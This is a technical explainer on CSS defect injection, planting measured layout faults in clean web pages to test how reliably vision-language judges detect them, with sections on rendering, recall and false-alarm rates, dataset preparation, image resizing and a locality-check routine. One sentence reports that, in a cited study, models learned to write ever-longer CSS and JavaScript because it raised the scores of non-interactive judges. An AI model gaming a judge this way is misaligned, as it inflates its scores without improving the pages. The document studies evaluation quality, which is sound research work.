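# Injecting controlled CSS defects to measure how sensitive vision-language judges are to layout errors

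## What CSS defect injection measures

CSS defect injection tests automated judges of web pages. An experimenter takes a page with no visible defects, changes its styling by a known amount, renders it again and checks whether the judge reports the fault. Suppose a pricing page has a row of three equal cards with 16 px gaps between them, 24 px of padding and 16 px text, and the experimenter moves the middle card down by 4 px. Whether a vision-language model reports the shift from a screenshot depends on the model, the size and kind of change and, to a large degree, the question the experimenter asks.

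### From code to pixels

A web page reaches the browser as text. The HTML holds the content and its nesting (a row that contains three cards, each with a heading, a paragraph and a button), and the CSS sets the appearance. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements, the document object model (DOM). It combines this tree with the styles, calculates each element's position and size, and then fills in the pixels. web.dev's *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint* calls these last two steps layout and paint.

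According to MDN's *CSS box model*, every visible element is a box. Padding lies between the content and the border, and margin lies outside the border. The row's gap setting fixes the space between neighbouring cards. An operator (a rule that changes one kind of CSS property) can therefore change the 24 px of padding around a card's text or the 16 px gap between cards without changing the other. The browser can also report an element's bounding box, the rectangle it occupies on the rendered page. If each card is 320 px wide and 200 px high, the middle card's box starts 336 px from the left end of the row and 0 px from its top. After the shift, the box is still 336 px from the left but 4 px from the top.

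An element seldom moves without moving others. Chrome for Developers' *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* explains that font size and line breaks affect the shape of a paragraph, which affects where the next paragraph goes. Recalculating these positions is usually called reflow, the Gecko browser engine's term for what WebKit's developers call layout, according to web.dev's *How browsers work*. Reflow matters to an experimenter because two similar edits can change different amounts of the page. A relative offset of 4 px lowers the middle card and leaves everything else in place. Adding 4 px of top margin also lowers the card, but in an ordinary flexible row whose cards have no fixed height, the row grows by 4 px, the two outer cards stretch to fill it, and everything below the row moves down.

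A CSS pixel is a unit of layout, and the number of physical pixels used to draw it varies by display. The *devicePixelRatio property*, documented on pub.dev, gives the ratio between the two. At a ratio of 2, the 4-pixel shift occupies 8 rows of the screenshot, but shrinking the image before the model receives it reduces that number. On a 1280 by 800 screenshot at a ratio of 1, the shift is half a percent of the image's height. The card uncovers a strip above it and covers one below, and together these strips contain 2,560 of the image's roughly one million pixels, not counting the text that moved with the card.

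### Why models grade pages from screenshots

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. A VLM judge is a VLM that receives a screenshot of a rendered page and returns a score, a verdict or a list of faults. The demand for such judges comes from code generation. A test can run a sorting function and compare its output with the right answer, but a page can load without errors and still have a button covering its heading. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that mechanical pass/fail tests are no longer enough once the user's intent includes appearance and interaction.

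The judges receive different inputs. The screenshot judge in *BoT-GRPO* (2026) gets the user's prompt and the rendered page but not the source code, so that its score reflects only layout, colour and typography. The judge in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) rates the rendered page and the code separately, on scales from 1 to 10. In *WebCoder* (2026), the model GLM-4.6V compared screenshots of the finished site with reference prototypes, while another model operated the site to check that it worked.

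Validating a judge by its agreement with human raters reveals little about whether it can detect a card 4 px out of line. The Qwen Team's judge, which received source code along with screenshots, graded the work of eight models on 671 web development tasks. Its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 or 0.905, depending on which model did the judging, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual pairings. A judge can apparently put models in nearly the right order while disagreeing with people about many individual pages, and neither measure identifies the faults it missed.

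Those faults matter more once the score becomes a training signal. If a judge cannot detect a misaligned card, training on its scores gives a model no push towards aligning the card. The reverse can happen too: in the experiments of *The Verification Horizon*, models learned to write longer and longer CSS and JavaScript because this raised the scores of judges that did not interact with the page. (A single screenshot also shows a page in one state only. Menus that open on a click, or a form's response to bad input, are outside what the method can test.)

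### A fault with a known answer

*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) creates defects by changing a page's code and then rendering the page, rather than by collecting real pairs of good and bad pages and having people mark the differences. Real sites rarely supply two screenshots that differ in one small property, and human annotators tend to record differences that are conspicuous or easy to name, which leaves subtle ones under-represented. With an injected defect, nobody has to spot the fault to label it. For the example, the record would hold the element (the middle card), the property (its vertical offset), the amount (4 px) and the bounding box. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same for phone screens. It edits the HTML, reads the changed element's rectangle from the browser, and passes only the screenshot to the judge.

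The experimenter also controls the size of each defect, and can move the same card by 1, 2, 4 or 8 px while keeping everything else fixed. This makes it possible to measure the judge's sensitivity as a detection threshold, whereas a collection of found bugs would give only a pass rate.

The record shows only what the experimenter changed in the code. Another CSS rule may override the edit, leaving the screen unchanged, or reflow may spread the change beyond its intended target. Even a visible change may not make the page worse. If all three cards move down by 4 px together, the row is as tidy as before. Sun and colleagues deliberately include pages like this, with the same change on every similar element. They call these pages hard negatives, and a judge should report no defect in them.

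### Recall and false alarm rate

Two quantities describe how a judge performs on such a test:

- recall = injected defects that the judge finds ÷ all injected defects
- false alarm rate = clean pages on which the judge reports a fault ÷ all clean pages

Where the judge compares two versions, no-change pairs (two renders of the same page) take the place of the clean pages.

Suppose a judge sees a mix of faulted and clean pages and only has to say whether each page has a fault. A judge that flags every page has a recall of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%. One that flags no pages scores 0% on both, and one that flags 30% of pages at random scores about 30% on both. The first has perfect recall and the second has a perfect false alarm rate, but none of the three is useful, because each flags faulted and clean pages at the same rate. Either number is nearly meaningless without the other, because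 the difference between them measures how well the judge distinguishes faulted pages from clean ones.

Real models come close to both extremes. Sun and colleagues found that four of nine open VLMs flagged nearly every clean page. Zhang and colleagues found that two models made no false reports on 500 no-change pairs, largely because they reported almost nothing on any pair.

A single combined score depends on the mix of faulty and clean pages, so it doesn't solve the problem. The *DiffSpot* test has 3,900 changed pairs and 500 unchanged ones, so a program that always answers "no difference" is right 11.4% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would be right 88.6% of the time. Precision, the share of flagged screens that really have a fault, also depends on the mix. *Owl Eyes* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports it alongside recall. If a judge with a recall of 80% and a false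 alarm rate of 40% sees 1,000 pages, 100 of them faulty, it flags 80 faulty pages and 360 clean ones, for a precision of 18%. If 500 of the pages are faulty, the same judge has a precision of 67%.

The 360 are the main problem for anyone who wants to use a judge as a filter. Sun and colleagues point out that a judge flagging most clean pages saves no review time, because a person still has to look at nearly every page.

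Recall also depends on what counts as finding a defect. The judge that flags every page has 100% recall only if reporting that something is wrong is enough. It loses most of that recall if it must name the middle card or draw a box around it.

### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

Saying that a judge "can see" the 4 px shift might mean that it detects a difference between two versions, picks the intact version as better, or finds the fault without another version to compare. A judge that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at another.

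*DiffSpot* tests whether a judge can notice differences between two screenshots. The judge gets both and lists what changed, without having to evaluate the design. "The middle card is lower in the second image" is a complete answer, whether the second image shows the defective page or the repaired one.

To state a preference, a judge must decide which page is better. It might report the shift correctly and still pick the faulted page, for example because it treats the offset as deliberate emphasis on the middle plan, which pricing pages do use. Conversely, a model that scores each screenshot separately can rank a pair correctly without identifying what differs between them. In *UIClip*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on original web pages and deliberately damaged copies so that the originals would score higher. Guessing alone also gets half of all pairs right.

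When a judge sees only one page, it must decide whether there is any fault to find, and it must infer the intended layout from the page itself (the outer cards share a top edge and the middle one does not). Knowing the design rule is not enough for this. The frontier models that Sun and colleagues tested correctly answered at least 28 of 31 general design questions posed in text, yet none reliably found faults on unmarked screenshots. Finding a defect on a single page does not guarantee finding it in a comparison either, at least in principle. A judge could flag the low card on a single page but report no change when shown two nearly identical screenshots.

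The judge's job determines which ability to test. A judge that checks a page against a prototype, as in *WebCoder*, needs to notice differences, while one that scores a single screenshot, as in *BoT-GRPO*, needs to find faults without a reference. A good result on paired screenshots is weak evidence that a judge can find faults in a single one.

### Origin in mutation testing

The idea of planting faults to test a tester comes from software engineering, where Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed mutation testing in 1978, in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. According to Cummings (2019), in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*, the programmer makes a single syntactic change to a program and runs the existing tests on the altered copy, called the mutant. If the mutant passes, the tests have missed the change, and the programmer needs to add a test that distinguishes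 the two programs. In CSS defect injection, the clean page corresponds to the original program, the judge to the test suite, and recall to the share of mutants the suite catches.

The analogy with mutation testing has limits. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) sets out the method's assumptions. One is that a competent programmer's work is correct or close to correct, so small changes are the right ones to try. Another, the coupling effect, is that test data that exposes the simplest mutants will often expose the wider set of nearby wrong programs too. Nothing guarantees a coupling effect for visual judges. Zhang and colleagues found that detection varied greatly with the CSS property that changed, so success with one operator is poor evidence of success with another. Mutation testing also starts from a program that passes its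 own tests, whereas a VLM judge may report defects on an unmodified page, so the experiment has to include clean pages.

Researchers have only recently applied defect injection to screens. In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained OwlEye, a detector of display bugs in phone apps, partly on screenshots onto which they had pasted faults. In 2024, Wu and colleagues instead created defects by changing the page's own styling, to make training data for UIClip. DiffSpot and ScreenProof, both from 2026, use code changes to test general-purpose VLMs. DiffSpot shows the model both versions, while ScreenProof shows it a single screen.

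## Preparing clean pages and rendering them consistently

An experimenter should inject defects into a set of pages that have no visible faults, and the browser must render each page the same way every time. Otherwise the judge may report a real fault or difference that the experimenter didn't introduce.

### Where the pages come from

Live sites are the most realistic source and the hardest to work with. A site can change between two visits, and other people own its text and images. Saving a screenshot freezes the page but leaves no CSS to edit. Sun and colleagues included 120 real phone screenshots in their main test, all as clean examples. Finding usable screenshots is slow. By 23 October 2026, they had accepted 458 of the 8,755 images they had gathered from brand sites, design guides, code repositories and videos. More than half were composites of several screens. They recorded each image's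 source, date and terms of use.

A second option is to have a language model rewrite a real page as self-contained HTML, a single file that needs nothing from the network. To do this, Zhang and colleagues started with a million popular sites from each of two lists, the Chrome User Experience Report and Majestic, and collected 17.75 million addresses from the sites' own page indexes. A shop may have thousands of product pages built on one template, so they kept one address for each distinct HTML structure, which left 9.04 million. They rendered the pages in headless Chromium (a browser running without a window) at 1280 by 800 pixels and had a language model regenerate them. Regenerating the pages kept third-party licensed content out of the released dataset.

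The rewritten page may drift from the original, so Zhang and colleagues compared screenshots of the two using CLIP, a model that turns each image into a vector. The angle between two vectors measures how similar the images are. They kept a page only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.70. They chose this threshold after inspecting about 200 pairs that scored between 0.65 and 0.75 and finding that the layout and fonts survived above 0.70, while the layout began to drift below it. The threshold removes bad copies, but pages that pass may still have small faults, since the same team found that many single-property CSS changes barely affect CLIP distances.

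Three VLMs also checked whether the regenerated pages looked real. They rated 501 originals and their copies from 1 to 5, one image at a time, without knowing which was which. The paper reports differences within 0.3 points, although its breakdown includes one of 0.40. The copies scored slightly higher than the originals in every group. No people took part in this audit, and all three models were among the 13 that the benchmark later tested. The score differences between each original and its copy were almost uncorrelated across the three models, so the audit supports at most a claim about averages, and a designer might still see at once which page a model wrote.

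The third option is to have a model generate pages from written briefs. Sun and colleagues wrote 14 briefs, including one for a file browser, and had a model build each in eight phone design languages (a phone maker's rules for shapes, colours, icons and controls), in light and dark mode. This yielded 223 of the 224 planned pages. The experimenter controls all the code and can require every button and list row to be labelled by kind, which makes it easy to find elements to change. However, the pages are less realistic because they are a model's imitations of apps.

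Clean and faulted pages should come from the same source. Sun and colleagues found this out while training their small judge, ProofJudge. In one early run, every faulty training image was a generated page, while real screenshots appeared only as clean examples. The resulting model flagged 4% of clean real screens and 49% of clean generated ones, because it had partly learned to recognise the source of the page instead of the fault.

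### Checking that clean pages are clean

A layout fault left in a supposedly clean page matters more when the judge sees a single page than when it compares two versions. In a comparison, a button that overlapped its heading before injection does so in both versions, so the judge has no difference to report. On a single page, if the judge reports the overlap, it is correct, but the scoring counts the report as a false alarm.

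Faults left in the supposedly clean pages can greatly inflate a judge's measured false alarm rate. Suppose 10% of these pages contain a real fault, and a judge reports 60% of those faults but flags only 5% of the truly clean pages. Its measured false alarm rate is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%, about twice the true figure, and more than half of its "false alarms" are correct findings. The error penalises better judges more, because they find more of the leftover faults. Each leftover fault also appears in every copy of the page with an injected defect, where a box drawn around the leftover fault counts as a wrong answer.

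Sun and colleagues accepted a generated page if two model judges, checking it item by item, gave it at least 6.0 out of 10 for following its design language. Of the 223 pages, 80% passed, including all those in Apple's and Google's styles but only 57% of those in the style of Honor's MagicOS 11, whose public documentation is thin. This check covers only a brand's published rules, so a page can pass even if a button overlaps a list. When two models looked for general defects on 64 of the generated pages, one found defects on 7 pages and the other on 9, mostly overlaps.

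Two later audits measured how many labels were still wrong. In the first, one team member checked 481 test items by hand and judged 85 (18%) to be mislabelled. Some were pages labelled clean that had a fault, and others were pages labelled faulty whose change was hidden or still looked fine. Excluding the 85 items changed each judge's F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by at most 0.01 and did not change the judges' ranking.

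The team removed about 3% of the test's 2,765 screenshots. If the unchecked items have the same error rate as the checked ones, about 400 more bad labels remain. Removing those may well leave the ranking unchanged too, but the absolute scores are less certain than the small change in F1 suggests.

The second audit covered only clean pages. Three AI systems, working without labels, drew boxes around anything wrong on 75 clean generated pages. On 13 of the pages at least two systems boxed the same place, such as a send button cut off at the edge of the screen. If all 13 faults are real, a perfect judge would flag 13 of the 75 pages. Its false alarm rate would be 17%, and it would fail the 15% limit that Sun and colleagues set for a usable judge. Removing the 13 pages lowered the rate of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model in the test, from 20% to 16%. (Argon was also one of the three auditors,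 so the removal probably flatters it.)

Agreement between models doesn't establish that something is a fault. On six more pages, the models complained only about the cut-off last column of a row that scrolls sideways. Designers often cut the column on purpose to show that the row continues, so the team still counted those pages as clean. An experimenter therefore has to write down what counts as a fault before anyone looks at the pages. A sensible procedure is to have two or three models mark suspicious places, then have a person judge each one and check a random sample of the unmarked pages. These models should not be the ones under test.

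### Rendering the same page twice

A browser can draw one file in more than one way, and a stray difference spoils a comparison. It can also make a correct CSS edit fail the locality check, which requires that nothing outside the target element changes. The experimenter has to control the following:

- Browser version and operating system. Another version may round a width differently or smooth the edges of letters differently. The usual remedy is to run every render in the same container image.
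- Fonts. If a font is missing, the browser substitutes another, whose letter widths can move line breaks, or draws an empty box for each character it has no shape for. Zhang and colleagues dropped 30 candidate pairs because their browser lacked fonts for Korean, Thai and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Web fonts also need time to load before the capture.
- Animation. Two screenshots taken a moment apart can catch a carousel, a fading menu or a blinking text cursor at different stages. The experimenter has to switch these off or hold them at a fixed frame.
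- Lazy loading. Many pages delay loading an image until the reader scrolls near it, so a capture of the full page may contain blank rectangles. A judge that reports missing images there is right.
- Viewport and device scale. A different width can rearrange the whole page, and a different device pixel ratio changes the size of the screenshot.
- Dates, random numbers and network content. A page that prints today's date or loads an advertisement will look different tomorrow.

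Self-contained HTML removes most of the network problems, and Zhang and colleagues also filtered out pages with dynamic tags. Checking that pages render consistently is still worthwhile. For a later experiment, Sun and colleagues rebuilt 128 faulted pages from their records, compared each with its stored screenshot, and excluded the three that didn't match.

The same check supplies the no-change pairs. Copying one screenshot would also give the judge two identical pictures, but rendering the page twice tests the setup as well. If a program finds even one differing pixel, the experimenter should fix the renderer before treating a judge's reported difference as an error. A judge that makes no false reports on *DiffSpot*'s 500 pairs could still have an underlying false-report rate of up to about 0.6%, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is then roughly 3 divided by the number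 of pairs. With 50 pairs, that limit is about 6%.

### What size the judge receives

The model may receive a smaller image than the one the browser rendered. If an experimenter sends a 1280 by 1600 px screenshot to gpt-5.1, an older model that OpenAI still offers, the interface by default scales it down until its shorter side is 768 px, giving 768 by 960. This scales every length by 768 ÷ 1280 = 0.6, so a 2 px shift becomes 1.2 px. Because the pixel grid can't represent a 0.2 px movement exactly, that fraction appears only as a slight change of shade along the element's edges. A 1280 by 800 px screenshot would shrink only to 1228 by 768, and the shift would be 1.9 px.

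Newer models accept larger images, but the size rules differ by provider. Anthropic's *Vision* lists two limits, one on the image's longer side and one on the number of 28 by 28 px patches needed to cover it. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 px and 4,784 patches, while other Claude models accept up to 1,568 px and 1,568 patches. OpenAI uses 32 by 32 px patches and lets the user choose a level of detail. The table applies these rules to an ordinary browser window and to a capture of a long page.

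| Model and setting | 1280 × 800 becomes | 1280 × 4000 becomes | 2 px shift on the long page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | unchanged | 824 × 2576 | 1.3 px |
| Earlier Claude models | unchanged | 502 × 1568 | 0.8 px |
| gpt-6-astra, "original" (default) | unchanged | unchanged | 2 px |
| gpt-6-astra, "high" | unchanged | 896 × 2800 | 1.4 px |
| gpt-6-astra, "low" | 512 × 320 | 164 × 512 | 0.3 px |
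| gpt-5.4, "high" (default) | unchanged | 655 × 2048 | 1.0 px |

Google's *Media resolution* says that Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use about 1,120 tokens per image by default, 280 at the lowest setting and 2,240 at the highest. The guide doesn't give pixel sizes, so an experimenter can't calculate how resizing affects a 2 px shift. Google's *Vision understanding* confirms that the token budget determines how much an image shrinks for Gemma 4, Google's open model. For Gemini, the practical option is to run the same pairs at two settings and check whether recall changes.

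Zhang and colleagues sent their screenshots at 1280 by 800, a size that the current resizing rules leave unchanged for both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. If the same rules applied when they ran the test, shrinking can't explain what those two models missed.

The simplest protection is to capture one browser window at a time instead of the full page. The experimenter can cut a long page into window-sized pieces or crop to the relevant part. A crop has to include whatever makes the fault visible. If the middle pricing card sits 4 px too low, for example, the crop needs to show a neighbouring card for comparison. The clean and faulted versions need the same crop, and the target shouldn't always be in the centre, or the judge could use its position to find the fault. Cropping also makes the task easier because the judge has less to search, so results from crops and whole windows shouldn't be averaged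 together.

Rendering a 1280 by 800 window at a device pixel ratio of 2 turns a 2 px shift into 4 px, provided the interface doesn't shrink the image. Under Anthropic's resizing rules, the newer Claude models would reduce the resulting 2560 by 1600 image to about 2420 by 1512, leaving a shift of 3.8 px. The older models would reduce it to about 1389 by 868, leaving 2.2 px, only slightly more than the 2 px in an ordinary capture.

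Resizing the picture before sending it is safer, because the experimenter can then check that the two reduced versions still differ. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes code that computes the final size and describes a setting, "oversized_image": "error", that makes the interface reject a picture it would otherwise shrink. According to the same guide, Claude gives coordinates in the resized picture, so an unnoticed reduction also puts the judge's boxes in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* shows the resized dimensions for a given model and setting. The setting should be explicit in every request, since OpenAI's default means "original" for gpt-6-astra and "high" for gpt-5.4, and two models tested on the defaults may receive different pictures of the same long page. Saving the picture as PNG keeps every pixel, whereas Anthropic cautions that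 lossy formats such as JPEG can introduce artefacts, which on a faint 1 px border may be as large as the defect itself.

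## Changing CSS by a known amount and checking the result

Once the clean pages render identically every time, any difference between two renders comes from the experimenter's edit. The edit is usually a single line of CSS, but how far it moves elements on the screen depends on the rest of the page. The experimenter therefore has to choose an operator, apply it at several magnitudes and measure each edit's effect in the browser.

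### Operators for common layout errors

The table lists operators for the most common layout errors, applied to the pricing page.

| Operator | Example | Unit of magnitude | Series to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | `transform: translateY(4px)` | px moved | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Margin | `margin-left: 4px` on one card | px added | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Padding | `padding: 28px`, was 24px | px added per side | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
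| Gap | `gap: 20px`, was 16px | px added per gap | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Overlap | `transform: translateY(-16px)` on a button | px of overlap | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Type size | `font-size: 14px`, was 16px | px removed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Line height | `line-height: 1.38`, was 1.5 | em removed | 0.06, 0.12, 0.24, 0.48 |
| Letter spacing | `letter-spacing: 0.06em` | em added per character | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.24 |

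Most of the series double at each step, which covers a wide range with few renders when a judge's threshold is still unknown.

A shift is the cleanest of these operators. According to W3C's *CSS Transforms Module Level 1* (2017), the browser applies a transform after it has sized and positioned the elements, so the neighbours stay where they were. However, Quan (2016) points out on a W3C mailing list that any transform value other than `none` also creates a stacking context (a group of elements that the browser layers as one unit) and a containing block for fixed-position elements inside it. A shifted card can end up in front of something it used to lie behind. Adding `transform: translateY(0)` to the clean version gives both renders these side effects without moving the clean card.

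Adding margin to a single card makes the spacing uneven. With fixed-width cards, 4 px of left margin on the third card widens the gap before it to 20 px, while the other gap stays at 16 px. Vertical margins are less dependable, because in ordinary block layout the margins of two neighbours merge and only the larger one counts. If a heading has a bottom margin of 24 px and the paragraph below it has a top margin of 16 px, raising the paragraph's margin to 20 px does not move anything. Under the flexbox specification from W3C (2017), the margins of a flexible row do not merge with those of its contents, so a margin on a card takes effect.

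Increasing the row's `gap` widens both gaps equally, so the row stays evenly spaced and the edit suits only tests that compare two versions. The visible change can be smaller than the change in the code. If the three cards share a fixed row width of 992 px, raising the gap from 16 to 20 px makes each card 2.7 px narrower and moves the middle card's left edge by only 1.3 px.

If the card's width includes its padding, increasing the padding from 24 to 28 px narrows the text column from 272 to 264 px and makes the card at least 8 px taller. A line that only just fitted before will wrap, and the card gains the height of a whole extra line. If the width excludes the padding, the text column doesn't change and the card widens to 328 px.

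The size of an overlap is the distance the element moves minus the gap that was there before. If a button is 12 px below a paragraph, shifting it up by 16 px produces 4 px of overlap. Even then, the button may not touch the letters, because a line of text has a few blank pixels above and below them. A negative top margin can create the same overlap, but it also pulls up whatever follows the button. The stacking order matters too, because a solid button hides the text beneath it, while text on top of a button remains partly readable.

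Reducing type size in equal steps can shrink a paragraph by unequal amounts, because the number of lines may change. Suppose a 150-character paragraph is set in the 272 px column, with a line height of 1.5 and an average character half as wide as the type size. At 16 px, about 34 characters fit on a line, so the paragraph takes five lines and is 120 px tall. At 15 px it still takes five lines and is 7.5 px shorter. At 14 px it fits on four lines and is 84 px tall, a further drop of 28.5 px. A judge that notices the 14 px version may be responding to the missing line rather than to the smaller letters.

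Letter spacing adds up horizontally and line height vertically. At a font size of 16 px, 0.06 em is just under 1 px. Adding that much letter spacing widens a 34-character line by about 33 px, enough to push a word onto the next line. Adding the same amount to the line height makes a five-line paragraph about 5 px taller. The experimenter can isolate letter spacing by using single-line labels, and type size by forcing the paragraph's line breaks.

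### The three-card row, lowered in two ways

The middle card makes it easy to measure the difference between a change in the CSS and the resulting change on screen. Suppose a heading starts 32 px below the row. The table gives vertical positions in pixels, measured from the top of the row on the clean page.

| Edit to the middle card | Middle card | Outer cards | Heading starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
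| None | 0 to 200 | 0 to 200 | 232 |
| `transform: translateY(4px)` | 4 to 204 | 0 to 200 | 232 |
| `margin-top: 4px`, row free to grow | 4 to 204 | 0 to 204 | 236 |
| `margin-top: 4px`, row fixed at 200 px | 4 to 200 | 0 to 200 | 232 |

The transform misaligns both the top and bottom edges of the middle card. The margin in a growing row misaligns only the top edge, because the bottoms of all three cards still line up. When the judge sees both versions side by side, the margin edit produces far more changed pixels to notice, since the heading and everything after it have moved. When the judge sees only the faulted page, the margin edit leaves one misaligned edge to notice instead of two.

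The last row of the table follows from a flexbox specification rule quoted in dholbert's Firefox bug report, *Firefox stretches flex items to container's cross-size, in some multi-line cases*: in a single-line row of fixed height, a stretched item's outer size equals the inner size of the row. The outer size includes the margin, so the card itself shrinks to 196 px. The middle card also shrinks in a row that is free to grow if an outer card holds the most text and the middle card was stretched by at least 4 px to match it.

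These three edits all contain the number 4, but each affects the page differently. The experimenter should therefore record the rendered displacement as well as the CSS value, rather than pool the edits under "4 px". The browser function `getBoundingClientRect()` measures rendered position, including the effect of transforms. Searchfox's *getBoundingClientRect* tests this by placing an element 5 px from the left, adding a 5 px margin and a 10 px translation, and checking that the function returns 20. The older `offsetTop` and `offsetLeft` ignore transforms and would give a displacement of zero for the shifted card.

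### DiffSpot's operators and tiers

*DiffSpot* has 13 operators, which Zhang and colleagues sort into four families.

| Family | Operators |
|---|---|
| Typography | font weight, font size, letter spacing, line height, text |
| Colour | colour, opacity, gradient |
| Layout | position, spacing, justify |
| Shape | border, rounded |

The "spacing" operator covers padding, margin and gap. "Justify" redistributes a container's items along its main axis, such as from the left to the centre. "Border" changes the colour of an outline, "gradient" changes the direction in which a background shades from one colour to another, and "text" replaces characters, which isn't a CSS change. About half of the operators concern layout as this test defines it: the three in the layout family, plus font size, letter spacing and line height. An overall *DiffSpot* score therefore combines sensitivity to layout with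 sensitivity to colour, corners and spelling.

The regenerated pages use Tailwind CSS, a styling framework with ready-made classes such as `p-6` for 24 px of padding. Most of the edits swap one class for another, for example by replacing `rounded-lg` with `rounded-none`. For letter spacing and line height, the program that makes the edits adds an inline style marked `!important`, which overrides almost any competing rule. Zhang and colleagues say that Tailwind's scale for these two properties is too narrow to guarantee a visible difference. This is convincing for letter spacing, since the default classes in Tailwind CSS's *Theme variables* run only from −0.05 to 0.1 em, but less convincing for line height, where the defaults range from 1.25 to 2 times the type size.

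Each operator comes in three difficulty tiers:

| Tier | Ten step-based operators | Letter spacing and line height | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 to 5 steps | ±0.20 em | 5 or more characters |
| Medium | 2 steps | ±0.12 em | 2 to 4 characters |
| Hard | 1 step | ±0.06 em | 1 character |

A step is one place along a Tailwind scale, and its size in pixels depends on where the edit starts. On the default version 3 scale, documented in Tailwind CSS's *customizing spacing*, one step up takes 20 px to 24 px, 64 px to 80 px, and 320 px to 384 px. All three would be Hard edits, with changes of 4, 16 and 64 px. An Easy edit of three steps up from 4 px ends at 10 px, a change of 6 px. So a Hard edit to a large space can move elements much further than an Easy edit to a small one.

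Spacing steps are somewhat more even as proportions, which may be closer to what a viewer responds to, but from 4 px upwards they still range from about 7% to 50% of the starting value. Colour steps are uneven too. On Tailwind's lightness scale of 0 to 100, the palest grey differs from the next by 1.8 points, while greys 300 and 400 differ by 16.5. The Tailwind version can also matter, because version 4 multiplies the number in a spacing class by a base unit, as in Tailwind's `mx-6` example, so there are now classes between the old steps. Zhang and colleagues specify the tiers in steps and don't name a version.

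The steps for "justify" and "gradient" are little more than positions in a list. Left-aligned, centred and spread-out items have no natural order of size, and neither do horizontal and diagonal shading. The paper's claim that difficulty is strictly ordered within each operator is therefore hard to accept for these two, at least as it applies to what appears on the screen.

A class swap can also change more than one property. Each of Tailwind's default font-size classes also sets a line height, so changing `text-base` to `text-sm` reduces the font size from 16 to 14 px and the line height from 24 to 20 px. A five-line paragraph loses at least 20 px of height. If *DiffSpot*'s font-size operator uses the default classes, some of its pairs differ in line height as well as font size.

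The tiers work as intended for comparing models on a balanced mix of easier and harder changes, but they don't support a statement such as "this judge detects shifts above 4 px". That would require magnitudes in pixels, with the same element appearing at every magnitude. *DiffSpot*'s program made one candidate per tier from each source pair, but Zhang and colleagues then drew 100 candidates for each combination of operator and tier, and they describe no step that would keep the three versions of an element together.

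### The locality check

Zhang and colleagues use a "grounding gate" to guard against ineffective edits and spreading reflow. It accepts a pair only if the pair meets three conditions.

The selector (the expression that identifies the target in the code) must match an element on the rendered page, but the edit itself can break it. If the experimenter finds a card by its class `p-6` and then replaces that class with `p-8`, the selector matches nothing on the faulted page. Giving each target its own identifying attribute before the edit prevents this. It also prevents the selector from matching all three cards, in which case the edit would move them together.

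At least one pixel must change inside the target's box. Class swaps can easily fail this check. In Tailwind CSS's example `py-4 md:py-8`, the vertical padding is 16 px on narrow screens and 32 px on screens of medium width and above. *DiffSpot*'s program skips classes with prefixes such as `md:`, so it would change only `py-4`, which has no effect in a window 1280 px wide because `md:py-8` overrides it. Other edits have no visible effect on the element they target, such as rounding the corners of a box without a background or border, or applying a transform to a link inside a sentence.

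A CSS edit that doesn't change the rendered page is like what software testers call an equivalent mutant, an altered program that behaves exactly like the original. No test can catch an equivalent mutant, so each one left in the set makes the tests look worse than they are. An ineffective CSS edit likewise lowers a judge's recall, even though the judge is right to report nothing. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, but comparing images of the page before and after a CSS edit shows whether the edit changed anything at that window size. The result may not hold at other sizes, and the `py-4` edit that does nothing at 1280 px would be visible on a phone.

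The remaining condition is that no pixel changes outside the box. It catches reflow contamination, where an edit also shifts other elements and the record covers only part of the visible change. A judge that reports "the heading below the cards moved down" after the margin edit is correct, but its answer doesn't match a record that lists only the middle card.

In pseudocode, with a test for usable boxes added:

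```
function check_pair(page, selector, edit):
    before = render(page)
    after  = render(apply(edit, page))

    if count(before, selector) != 1 or count(after, selector) != 1:
        return "selector failed"

    old_box = bounding_box(before, selector)
    new_box = bounding_box(after, selector)
    if either box is empty or lies outside the window:
        return "no usable box"

    region  = pixels in old_box or new_box, edges rounded outward
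    changed = pixels that differ between before and after

    if no changed pixel lies inside region:
        return "no visible effect"
    if any changed pixel lies outside region:
        return "change spreads"
    return "accept"
```

The test for usable boxes comes from *DiffSpot*'s own experience. After the gate, Zhang and colleagues filtered out a further 475 records, leaving 20,629 candidates. In 190 of the removed records, the edit had pushed the target out of the window and the browser returned an empty or clipped rectangle. In another 168, more than 30% of the target extended below the bottom of the window, so that too little of the change was visible. (A record could fail on several grounds.)

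A change passes the check if the difference inside the box isn't zero. A single pixel that is one shade darker is enough, so a change can pass without being noticeable.

### Which box to compare

When an element is shifted, the check should allow changes anywhere in the union of its old and new boxes. The 4 px transform uncovers a strip above the middle card and covers one below it. A check that used only the new box would count the upper strip as a change outside the target, and one that used only the old box would count the lower strip. Either would reject a shift that affected nothing else, for any card whose colour differs from the background. For a long diagonal move, the allowed region should be the two boxes themselves rather than a larger rectangle drawn around both, which would include unrelated parts of the page.

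Zhang and colleagues never specify whether "the target element's bounding box" means the box before the edit, the box after it or the union of the two. Their account of the 190 failures suggests the box after the edit, because the edit left those targets without a usable rectangle. If the gate used only that box, it would reject most shifts of solid cards and keep shifts of elements that change little at their old position when they move, such as short text on a plain background. *DiffSpot*'s 300 position pairs would then be an unusual selection of shifts. Anyone who reuses the design should explicitly choose the union.

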